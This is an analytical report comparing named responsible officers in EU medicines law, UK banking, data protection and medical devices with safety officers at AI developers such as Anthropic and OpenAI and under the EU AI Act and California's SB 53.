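| Subject | Directive 2001/83/EC | Compromise text of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Residence | No express rule for QPs | The QP must reside and operate in the Union |
| Experience | Normally two years, in testing medicines | Conditions move to an annex; experience must also suit the types of product the QP certifies |
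| Support | The company provides the necessary facilities | The company provides the necessary resources and access, including to electronic systems |
| Inspection for a new licence | Before the authority grants the licence | Normally before, but afterwards in justified cases |
| Suspension of a QP | Optional, with no stated scope | Optional, but covers all manufacturing authorisations concerned |
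| Decentralised sites | No special rules | The QP of a central site supervises and audits them |

The rule on experience partly closes an old gap. Someone who had tested only tablets could meet the formal conditions set in 2001 and then certify vaccines. Under Article 152 of the compromise text, the company and the QP must both make sure that the QP's practical experience fits the products, so both could be at fault if it does not. The text does not define what counts as a fit, and the experience still need not include refusing a batch under pressure.

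The new directive moves the conditions for becoming a QP from the main articles to Annex III. *GMP Update*, an article on an industry website, explained this change when the Commission proposed the reform. The move has not made the entry requirements much easier, according to another article on the site, *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*.

The reform also softens the consequences for a company that loses its QP. The Commission had proposed requiring authorities to suspend or revoke marketing authorisations when a manufacturer no longer meets the conditions for its licence, which include having a QP. The compromise text changes "shall" to "may", so an authority could give a factory time to recruit if closing it would cause a shortage. But a company that knows the authority can be lenient has slightly less reason to fear a QP's resignation.

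### Decentralised sites

Some medicines have to be finished close to the patient, for example because they are made for one person or spoil within hours. The compromise text allows decentralised sites to carry out some of the manufacturing or testing of these medicines without a licence of their own. A central site holds the manufacturing licence, and its QP is responsible for the decentralised sites' work.

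Take an invented company with a central site in Belgium that makes a personalised cancer treatment. Twelve hospitals in four countries carry out the last steps. Before the hospital in Turin can start, the following has to happen:

1. The regulator approves the use of decentralised manufacturing for this medicine.
2. The company audits the hospital, and the QP confirms in writing that the company has verified its compliance with GMP.
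3. The Belgian company applies to the Italian authority to register the hospital, names a local contact and shows that the QP has the resources to supervise the site.
4. The Italian authority registers the hospital, and an EU database links it to the Belgian licence.

Once the hospital is working, Article 153 requires the QP to supervise compliance with GMP and the marketing authorisation. The QP must also conduct regular audits, "including periodic on-site visits". Every year the QP sends the Italian authority a list of changes at the hospital, and must immediately report any change that could affect quality or safety.

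This rule is stricter than the one Annex 16 applies to the Indian plant in the earlier example, which the German QP never has to visit. The difference is reasonable, because the hospital has no licence and no QP of its own. Spending two days a year at each of the twelve hospitals would take the QP 24 working days, not counting travel. Article 151 therefore requires resources in proportion to the number of sites and the work they do. The articles on the QP contain no similar staffing rule for a QP who serves twelve ordinary factories.

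It is less clear whether the QP has to make the visits personally. Article 153 gives the task to the QP, while other articles describe the audits as the company's responsibility. If national authorities let the QP send a trained auditor, the QP will again be reading someone else's report. Article 153 allows the Commission to adopt further rules on what the QP has to notify, but not on who makes the visits.

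The compromise text also gives the QP a direct duty to inform regulators. Suppose the QP finds that a freezer in Turin has been failing for weeks. Under Article 148, the marketing authorisation holder and the QP must inform the Belgian and Italian authorities, and those that supervise the marketing authorisation, without undue delay, even if a manager promises to deal with the problem.

French law already gave responsible pharmacists a comparable duty, and the judges in the Vepeside case faulted the pharmacist for not acting on it. The QP of a central site will likewise know what to do and have little excuse for not reporting. The articles on manufacturing still do not protect the QP from dismissal for reporting. They also limit this duty to decentralised production, so a QP at an ordinary factory does not gain the same legal ground for reporting to the authority.

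### Suspension and penalties

Article 154 keeps the current disciplinary rules, and suspending a QP remains optional for member states. It adds that any suspension applies to all the manufacturing authorisations concerned.

This changes little for a QP with one employer, but a contract QP who certifies for five companies could lose all five at once. That closes a loophole, since a QP whom one authority considers unsafe should not be able to keep working at another factory. However, the other four companies may have done nothing wrong, and each would need another QP before it could release a batch and would have to tell the authority about the unexpected replacement. Companies that share a QP will have good reason to keep a second one available.

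The word "concerned" leaves room for argument about licences in other countries. For decentralised production, the authorities of the central and local sites must cooperate on suspensions. Article 154 has no such requirement for a QP who works for two unrelated companies, one in Austria and one in Slovakia. General rules on cooperation between authorities might cover this case, but there is still no European register of QPs where the Slovak authority could look up an Austrian suspension.

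Article 206 requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for breaches of the national rules that implement the directive. The penalties must be no lighter than those for similar breaches of national law. The article lists subjects that the penalties must cover, including falsified medicines and pharmacovigilance but not certification by a QP. The list is not exhaustive. A country could fine an individual QP or QPPV, or continue to punish only companies.

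### What the new directive changes for QPPVs

Article 99 of the compromise text leaves the QPPV's position almost unchanged. It adds no required qualification, no approval by a regulator and no power to stop sales.

The changes affect the work around the QPPV. A company will need procedures for continuing safety monitoring for a period after its marketing authorisation ends, and the regulator must approve the length of that period before the withdrawal or revocation. This makes sense for a medicine whose harm appears late, or that patients still have at home. Article 99 does not specify whether the same QPPV must stay until the monitoring period ends, which could matter if the company is closing and has stopped paying its contractors.

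Certain wholesalers that trade medicines between member states will also have to record any suspected adverse reactions they hear about and pass them immediately to the marketing authorisation holder in the country where the medicine came from. The QPPV will need a way to receive reports from firms that may have no contract with the holder.

Other details will depend on later rules. In *The EU Overhauls Pharma Laws* (Pharmaceutical Online), Maarten Meulenbelt of the law firm Sidley Austin counts more than 100 implementing measures in preparation at EU level, besides those that all 27 member states must take. National legislators can still protect QPs and QPPVs from dismissal, or set penalties specific to them, when they write the directive into national law.

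## Named responsible persons in banking, medical devices and data protection since 2016

EU medicines law does not protect QPs or QPPVs from dismissal, and a QPPV can take up the post without a regulator's approval. The rules in banking, data protection and medical devices differ on these points. British financial regulators approve senior bankers individually and can fine or ban them. EU data protection law protects its named officer from dismissal for doing the job, but the company remains responsible for its own breaches. The EU's medical device rules also protect their named person, whose duties resemble those of a QP and a QPPV combined. Banking has the most evidence on how such a role works in practice.

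### Senior managers in British banks

A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), published by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), quotes the commission's remark that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, runs the regime jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The regime has applied to banks since March 2016, to insurers since December 2018 and to most other financial firms since December 2019.

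A bank that wants to appoint a finance director must first satisfy itself that the candidate is "fit and proper", which covers honesty, competence and financial soundness. It also collects references covering the past six years, so that people with poor records can't simply move to another bank. It then applies to the regulators, and the candidate may not start without their approval. A statement of responsibilities sets out what the new director is in charge of. The bank also keeps a map of how its senior managers' responsibilities fit together, and must assign certain subjects, including outsourcing and whistleblowing, to a named manager.

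If the bank later breaks a rule in the director's area, the regulators can fine or ban the director if they prove that he or she did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began. Managers may delegate work, as a QP may, if they take reasonable steps to supervise it.

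A second tier covers staff who are not senior managers but could cause significant harm. The bank itself certifies each year that they are fit for their jobs. This certification of people is unrelated to a QP's certification of batches.

Senior managers usually control a budget and a staff, which many QPs do not. In this respect the regime is closer to the American rule under which the supermarket president John Park was convicted. But a British bank has to put in writing who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong.

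### Device companies and data protection officers

Article 15 of the EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires a manufacturer to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person needs either a relevant degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience without the degree. A small company may use an outside contractor for the role.

At a company that makes insulin pumps, the named responsible person must ensure that staff check the pumps properly before release, keep the technical file up to date, monitor how the pumps perform in use and report serious incidents. The company may divide these duties among several people if it does so in writing. No one has to personally certify each batch before it leaves the factory. The company registers the person's name but doesn't need approval for its choice.

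Under Article 15, the person must "suffer no disadvantage" within the company for doing the job properly, and contractors have the same protection. The regulation sets no penalty for the individual, though national law may add one.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer, as must companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises the company, monitors its compliance and is the contact point for regulators. Under Article 38, the company may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may not hold another post that creates a conflict of interest. In 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined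 the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit.

A data protection officer who thinks a new product is illegal can tell the board but cannot stop the launch. If the authority later fines the company, the officer does not have to pay any of it. The officer's protection from dismissal is also limited, because a company can cite another reason, such as a reorganisation. German law requires serious grounds for dismissing an officer whom a company had to appoint. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted this stricter rule, provided a company can still remove an officer who is no longer fit for the job.

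| | Senior manager, UK banking | Device compliance person, EU | Data protection officer, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's approval | Required before appointment | None; the company registers the name | None; the company sends contact details |
| Power | Runs part of the business | Oversees checks before release and incident reports | Advises, monitors and reports to top management |
| Protection | None specific to the role | No disadvantage for doing the job properly | No instructions, dismissal or penalty for doing the job |
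| Personal sanction | Fine or ban for failing to take reasonable steps | None in the regulation; national law may add one | None in the GDPR for the company's breaches |

### What bankers told the regulators

The PRA carried out the largest official evaluation in 2019 and 2020. It surveyed 140 banks and insurers and received 120 replies. In each firm, the senior manager in charge of the regime answered one part and the staff who ran it answered another. Among the senior managers, 94% thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 83% reported better working practices in their immediate circle. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors found that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

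These figures are weaker than they look. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 institutions, and the PRA itself advised some caution for that reason. The sample's size would matter little if it was balanced, and 120 replies out of 140 is a high response rate. The more serious problem is that a regulator was asking the firms it supervises whether its rules work, and the person answering was often responsible for making them work.

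The PRA also cited a survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, which asked employees whether their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees have less reason than their managers to overstate the regime's benefits. But the mix of people surveyed changed over those years, and banks were also adjusting to other reforms.

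Two smaller studies in 2019 had similar weaknesses. The FCA interviewed 45 people at 15 firms for its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, according to Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* (2019). It did not check their answers against documents, as Worksmart's *FCA's SMCR Stocktake Report* notes. The FCA thought the results were broadly representative because the interviewees largely agreed with one another, but they also shared an interest in sounding diligent. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. It reported a real change in culture and more caution about risk, but less evidence of change among other staff, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*.

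Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes an academic study in which interviewees gave a more mixed account. Some saw more conscientious decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risks to protect themselves. Detailed records can result from either careful decision-making or self-protection, so they are poor evidence that decisions improved.

Half the firms in the PRA's survey also reported that risk aversion in the industry had increased. The PRA did not ask which risks the banks had stopped taking, so the increase could reflect fewer reckless loans as well as fewer sound loans to small businesses.

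None of these surveys and interviews compared banks under the regime with similar firms outside it. Insurers joined nearly three years after banks, but they are a poor comparison because they had a similar regime of their own for senior managers in the meantime, and their business is different.

### Approvals, investigations and fines

The regulators have mostly used the regime to choose and question managers. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It had never formally rejected anyone. Firms probably withdrew some of the 98 because the regulators had doubts, which would mean that the approval process screens people, but other candidates may have changed jobs or failed the bank's own checks.

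Firms must also notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, a total it called modest. It supervises approximately 7,850 senior roles, so this is roughly one notification a year for every 2,200 roles.

Freedom of information requests give a picture of the FCA's enforcement:

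- By September 2020, it had opened 34 investigations involving senior managers. The FCA noted that the regime had covered only 811 banks, building societies and credit unions until insurers joined, and about 48,000 other firms only since December 2019.
- By November 2021 the total for the whole regime was 54, with 65% unresolved and two penalties, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA's SMCR investigations halve, despite extension to almost 50,000 firms*.
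- A later count found 64 investigations and one enforcement action, according to Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*.
- City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reported 68 investigations since 2017. The FCA had closed 35 of them and issued final notices, its formal record of a penalty or ban, to two people.
- In November 2024, the FCA had 26 open investigations into individuals, 23 of them senior managers.

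Penalties are rare in all of the counts, though the counts differ slightly, perhaps because some cover only senior managers and others include more junior staff.

The best-known case concerned Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 the FCA and PRA jointly fined him £642,430, as GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* records. He had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns. A case closer to a QP's work came in April 2023, when the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. After TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018, many customers could not use them. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly managed the supplier that ran the project, but it did not accuse him of dishonesty. He had relied too easily on the supplier's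 assurances, and a QP who relies on somebody else's audit runs a similar risk.

Managers may take the regime seriously even if few are fined. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), a study in the Journal of Banking Regulation, found that the lack of enforcement mattered little except as a signal. An investigation alone can damage a banker's career, since someone under investigation for three years may struggle to find another job even if the FCA then drops the case. But if managers behave well because they overestimate the risk of enforcement, the effect may fade as the published totals become better known.

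### Evidence on pay and risk-taking

The PRA had stronger data on pay than on behaviour. Banks must defer part of senior staff's bonuses so they can cut or reclaim the money if problems emerge later. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 risk events that led them to cut somebody's variable pay. The PRA could not show that the regime had made these cuts larger or more frequent, because the pay rules predated the regime.

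Yerramilli (2025) compared British banks with EU banks to study what happened when the United Kingdom removed a cap on bankers' bonuses that the EU had introduced. British banks showed no significant increase in credit risk or in the risk of extreme losses, but their borrowing rose relative to their capital, and their shares became more sensitive to the wider market. This is better evidence than a survey because it measures outcomes and has a comparison group. Its main weakness is that the government announced the plan to remove the cap in September 2022 alongside tax cuts that threw British markets into turmoil, which could have affected British banks more than EU ones.

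The study can't show what naming responsible managers achieved, because it is about bonuses and the Senior Managers Regime was in force both before and after the bonus cap ended. Its results are consistent with personal responsibility and other post-crisis rules restraining bankers once the cap had gone, but equally consistent with the cap never having restrained much risk.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

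In July 2025 the British government and both regulators proposed simplifying the regime to halve its burden on firms. The government received 58 responses and published its decisions in April 2026 in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*. Firms complained that certifying staff every year meant thousands of assessments with no clear benefit. A small minority wanted to keep it because it extended personal accountability below the top managers.

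The regulators first made the changes that did not need new legislation, and most took effect on 24 April 2026. These included changes to criminal record checks, references and temporary cover for absent managers. The government put the larger changes into the Financial Services and Markets Bill, according to *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HFW.

On 22 October 2026 the regulators published proposals to use the powers in that bill. The proposals would end formal certification for about 139,000 people and save firms an estimated £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Firms would no longer need the regulators' approval to fill some senior roles and would only have to notify them of the appointment. The FCA acknowledged that it might have less information and fewer ways to prevent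 harm. Lawyers warned that the change could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. If Parliament passes the bill, the FCA hopes to introduce the changes in the second half of that year.

After ten years, the government wants to keep senior managers' personal duties and remove much of the checking around them. It based this judgement about cost and economic growth largely on what firms said. It did not measure whether certified staff had behaved better than others.

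### When an officer refuses to approve

Economists explain the effect of personal liability with a simple comparison, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. An officer refuses to approve something when

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of a sanction, *C* is what the sanction would cost the officer, and *G* is what the officer gains by approving. The model leaves out conscience, which makes many people refuse even when approval would pay.

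In an example with invented numbers, an officer must decide whether to approve a doubtful batch of tablets that has a 20% chance of harming someone. If it does, there is a 25% chance that the authorities will trace the decision and punish the officer, so *p* is 5%. The sanction would cost the officer €400,000: a €50,000 fine and €350,000 in lost earnings. Approving the batch brings a bonus and goodwill worth €10,000. The expected cost of approving it is 5% of €400,000, or €20,000, which is more than the benefit, so the officer refuses.

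| Situation | Expected cost of approving | Gain from approving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | €20,000 | €10,000 | Refuse |
| Authorities punish 5% of harmful approvals instead of 25% | €4,000 | €10,000 | Approve |
| The company pays the fine | €17,500 | €10,000 | Refuse |
| The company pays the fine and replaces €250,000 of lost earnings | €5,000 | €10,000 | Approve |
| An output bonus adds €30,000 | €20,000 | €40,000 | Approve |
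| Refusing brings a 10% risk of dismissal, which would cost €200,000 | €20,000 | €30,000 | Approve |
| Authorities punish only 5%, but the company reclaims €40,000 of deferred pay if the batch causes harm | €12,000 | €10,000 | Refuse |

An indemnity is a promise by the company to cover an officer's losses. The FCA bans firms from paying their employees' regulatory fines and also bans insurance against those fines. In this example the ban would make little difference, because most of the officer's loss is future earnings. A generous severance payment or a consulting contract could undo the deterrent without breaking the ban.

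Insurance for legal costs is easier to defend. Without it, an officer who did nothing wrong might accept a penalty because fighting the case would cost too much. It also makes approval slightly less risky for a careless officer, but an insurer can limit this by charging more, or refusing cover, where a company's controls are poor.

The risk of dismissal has a larger effect. If the officer might be dismissed for refusing, a sanction would have to cost them more than €600,000 to make refusal worthwhile. With effective protection from dismissal, the original €400,000 would be enough. In the Vepeside case, a harsher ban would have had to outweigh the factory pharmacist's fear of losing his job, while a rule like the one for device companies would have been meant to reduce that fear.

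Deferred pay can partly make up for rare sanctions. A company can reclaim a bonus without waiting years for a regulator or a court, so the officer is more likely to lose it. But the company has to be willing to reclaim it, and managers who pressed the officer to approve may prefer to let the officer keep it.

### Too much caution, and too few candidates

The officer's calculation leaves out patients, who may benefit from approval. Suppose there is a shortage and another batch has a 2% chance of causing €1 million of harm. The expected harm is €20,000, but having the medicine is worth €100,000 to patients, so approval is clearly better for them. An officer with a fixed salary and firm protection from dismissal might gain only €1,000 in goodwill by approving, while facing an expected sanction of €2,000, and would refuse. Heavy liability and strong job protection are each reasonable, but together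 they can make the officer too cautious.

A fault standard reduces this problem. If the regulator punishes only officers who did not take reasonable steps, a careful officer faces almost no risk in approving the second batch. But the officer has to know what counts as reasonable, and one who is unsure may order three legal opinions when one would be enough. In the PRA's survey, some firms attributed part of the increase in risk aversion to unclear expectations about documentation.

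Liability can also deter people from taking the job. Suppose even a careful officer has a 0.5% chance each year of being wrongly sanctioned. An officer who would lose €400,000 would need an extra €2,000 in annual pay to make up for that risk, while a better candidate, whose career is worth €2 million, would need €10,000. A company that offers everyone €2,000 will attract people with less to lose, and the threat of a sanction has less effect on them.

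Evidence from banking suggests that personal accountability discourages some people from taking senior posts, but that the effect is limited. When the regime started, lawyers reported that some bankers were avoiding senior posts or playing down their own importance, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*. By 2020, 83% of the firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had not made any senior role hard to fill. A few had trouble finding heads of operations, chief risk officers or non-executive directors. Some also found it hard to recruit from outside finance, especially in information technology, though demand for those skills was high anyway. The 2025 study in the Journal of Banking Regulation still found concerns about recruitment and retention. These sources do not show how many good candidates never applied.

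### What could apply to medicines

Written statements of responsibility would be most useful for QPPVs, whose duty is much less specific than a QP's. A statement could name who decides the QPPV's budget and which manager must answer the QPPV's warnings, so the authorities would know whom to question if a warning were ignored. In the Vepeside case, such a statement might have brought in the group's chairman, whom the pharmacists' order could not discipline.

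References from previous employers would also work outside banking. The EU has no register of QPs, so compulsory references covering six years would help a company hiring a QP from abroad. However, the PRA found that some employers struggled to decide what to include, and that a single adverse comment could make other firms nervous about hiring someone.

Article 15 of the Medical Devices Regulation bars a device company from disadvantaging its compliance person for doing the job properly. Member states could easily copy this rule for QPs, who do similar work in a similar kind of business. A QP would still have to show that they were dismissed for refusing a batch, so the rule would work better if the company had to give the authority its reasons for the dismissal.

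The findings on pay are harder to apply to QPs. Banks can hold back large bonuses for years, while a QP who lives mainly on a salary has little deferred pay to lose. The PRA's supervisors are also in regular contact with large banks and can ask a named manager about a problem long before it becomes an offence. A medicines inspector may not return to a factory for several years, so a QP would feel less of that pressure.

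Heavier liability probably increases caution more for some decisions than for others. Bankers considering a loan, QPPVs weighing reports of harm and QPs assessing an unexpected deviation all have to rely on judgement, so they might respond by asking for more paperwork or refusing too often. A QP whose tablets have failed a registered test has no such discretion, so extra liability there would mainly deter false signatures.

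## 2023 to 2026: safety officers at AI developers and in AI law

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, created a safety officer post in 2023, before any AI law required one. Other frontier AI developers spread similar work across committees, department heads and boards. AI laws in the EU and the United States mostly regulate the company and the safety documents it publishes, with far fewer rules about individuals within the company than medicines law has.

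### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's published safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. The first version, from September 2023, made a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring that the company carried out its commitments properly. The officer had to send a quarterly report, noting any deficiencies, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company alongside the board. The officer had to report substantial failures sooner.

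The officer's job was closer to a QPPV's than a QP's. The officer looked after a system and reported on its faults, but the clause that created the post gave the officer no power to approve or refuse a model. The emergency procedure did not mention the officer either. If a model passed the next danger level during training, Anthropic would convene a group including its chief executive and its head of information security.

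The officer later gained a power of approval. By May 2025 the duties included approving relevant decisions to train or deploy models, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research group SaferAI. Under the version in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer has six duties:

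- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
- overseeing how the company implements the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources;
- checking that major contracts, such as those with deployment partners, are consistent with the policy;
- receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy;
- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy;
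- proposing changes to it.

On paper, the duty over resources puts the officer in a better position than a QPPV, who can be responsible for a system while someone else controls its budget.

Most of the risk assessment goes into a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's specialists draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. They then send both to the chief executive and the officer, who together make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The two share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the trust.

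A QP signs for every batch, but Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every model. It publishes a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The officer approves "relevant" decisions, and under the policy the company determines which decisions are relevant.

The officer also has few fixed limits to apply. In the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI. The February 2026 rewrite removed the commitment to pause even if competitors do not. A Risk Report must now explain whether, and why, a model's benefits justify its risks.

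Critics had already objected to the amount of discretion in an earlier version. In a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one complained that safety measures had come to depend on the personal judgement of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer, Jared Kaplan, instead of the results of tests specified in advance. Much like the QP with the faulty dryer, the officer must judge whether a risk is negligible.

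### Who can overrule the officer

Both people known to have held the post were senior insiders. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. People of that rank are harder to pressure than the factory pharmacist in the Vepeside case. But they also help lead the work they are supposed to check, and as co-founders they presumably gain financially when the company does well. Data protection law forbids this kind of double role, and the Belgian authority fined Proximus for it.

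The policy's procedures for Risk Reports and its governance commitments do not specify whom the officer reports to or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Since both have to approve a Risk Report, the natural reading is that either can block it. On that reading, the officer has a veto much like the QP's, although nobody outside the company could enforce it.

The governance commitments set no minimum term or required qualifications for the officer, and they give the officer no special protection from dismissal. A chief executive who could not persuade the officer might therefore try to replace them. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of the policy, which could cover an officer who filed such a report. The promise would be less help to an officer who was dismissed after refusing to approve a model but had not reported a breach.

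The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. Their approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a company's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models are already creating it. Either body could then stop the report, even if the officer had approved it.

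Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval, according to the version history published by Anthropic (2026). The officer has one power that does not depend on the chief executive, which is to decide that the public version of a Risk Report leaves out important safety information. Once a model can automate AI research to a specified degree, that decision obliges Anthropic to commission an outside review. The chief executive, the board and the trust can each make the same decision. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release.

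Anthropic can also change the rules that the officer applies. It has issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A medicines company may have to ask a regulator before it lengthens a drying time, whereas Anthropic can change its thresholds without outside permission.

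Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and deals with legal requirements, including California's, in separate documents. The officer's legal position is therefore weak. If the company released a model without the officer's approval, it would break its own policy, but an authority could act only if it found a breach of the law or of a document that the law covers.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

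OpenAI's main advisory body on safety is a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, as Stelling and colleagues note, while the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. A member who thinks a model is too dangerous therefore has to persuade either leadership or the board.

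OpenAI has also had a head of preparedness, a post closer to an individual safety officer. In December 2025 it was recruiting someone to lead the technical strategy and execution of its preparedness framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It had moved a previous head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'*.

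In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the preparedness team. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Either way, OpenAI could rearrange these jobs as it liked, whereas a drug company has to notify regulators of a new QPPV.

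Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer. It refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them, so an outsider cannot tell from it who would decide to hold back a model. Several other companies have posts or committees that cover part of a safety officer's work:

- Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework does not clearly define the job.
- Cohere's chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist.
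- G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has a governance board made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, its heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and its general counsel.
- Amazon sends any test result above its danger threshold to the executive in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and its lawyers.
- At Naver, a South Korean company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision.

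### How the SaferAI study scored the role

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. One criterion was whether the company had an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% on this criterion, which means that its framework dealt with the subject well and had only minor gaps. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft scored 25% each, and the other eight companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero.

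A company that scores zero on this criterion can still have checks on its decisions. OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory committee and 90% for board oversight, while Anthropic scored 10% and 25%. The two companies have made different choices about whether to rely on a person or a group.

Risk managers distinguish between a "first line", which makes decisions and owns the resulting risks, and a "second line", which advises and challenges the decision-makers. The researchers could not tell which line Anthropic's officer belonged to, and therefore how independent the officer was. They scored version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025. Under the current version, the officer and the chief executive make decisions jointly, which suggests that the officer is in the first line. If so, someone else has to challenge the officer's decisions, and the researchers gave Anthropic only 25% for its arrangements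 to challenge management under the 2025 policy.

The scores measure what companies had written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company might have a strong safety officer its framework does not mention, or ignore one its framework describes in detail. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so G42's high marks for governance deserve some caution. The finding that few frameworks describe such an officer is easier to trust because readers can check it in the published documents.

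### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, and additional duties on those that provide the most capable models. It does not require these companies to name a safety officer.

The nearest equivalent is the authorised representative. Article 54 requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint one inside it, in writing, before putting a model on the market. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documents, keeps a copy of them, and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The representative can be a law firm or another company, whereas a QPPV must be a human being.

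The representative has no power to stop a release, but if it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end its appointment and immediately tell the AI Office why. A QP who leaves after a dispute has no similar duty to report under the 2001 medicines directive.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on these models in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act provides no fines for an employee who approved a dangerous model, but it extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches.

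The code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, deals more with individuals. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory must give the AI Office a safety framework and divide responsibility for severe risks between parts of the company. At least one member of the executive management, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor the work on risk. This executive must not also run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development.

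That separation is stricter than anything in the rules on QPs, since the head of manufacturing at a drug company may also be its QP. A chief science officer who leads research could not easily fill the monitoring role, but a signatory could give that role to one executive and the power to approve models to another. Under the code, the company chooses the executive, who does not need particular qualifications or the AI Office's approval and has no veto.

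### State laws in the United States

*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American states have passed modest laws that mirror what the industry already does, while more ambitious bills have failed. Most developers had not described a safety officer in their frameworks, so laws modelled on those frameworks were unlikely to require one.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The framework has to cover internal governance, but the company does not have to name anyone as responsible for safety. California can fine the company up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no penalty for the person whose decision led to the violation.

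However, SB 53 does protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A safety officer in San Francisco therefore has statutory protection written for that kind of job, which a QP does not get from EU medicines law. But the protection is for reporting a danger, so an officer who refuses to approve a model without reporting a danger to anyone the law specifies would find it harder to use.

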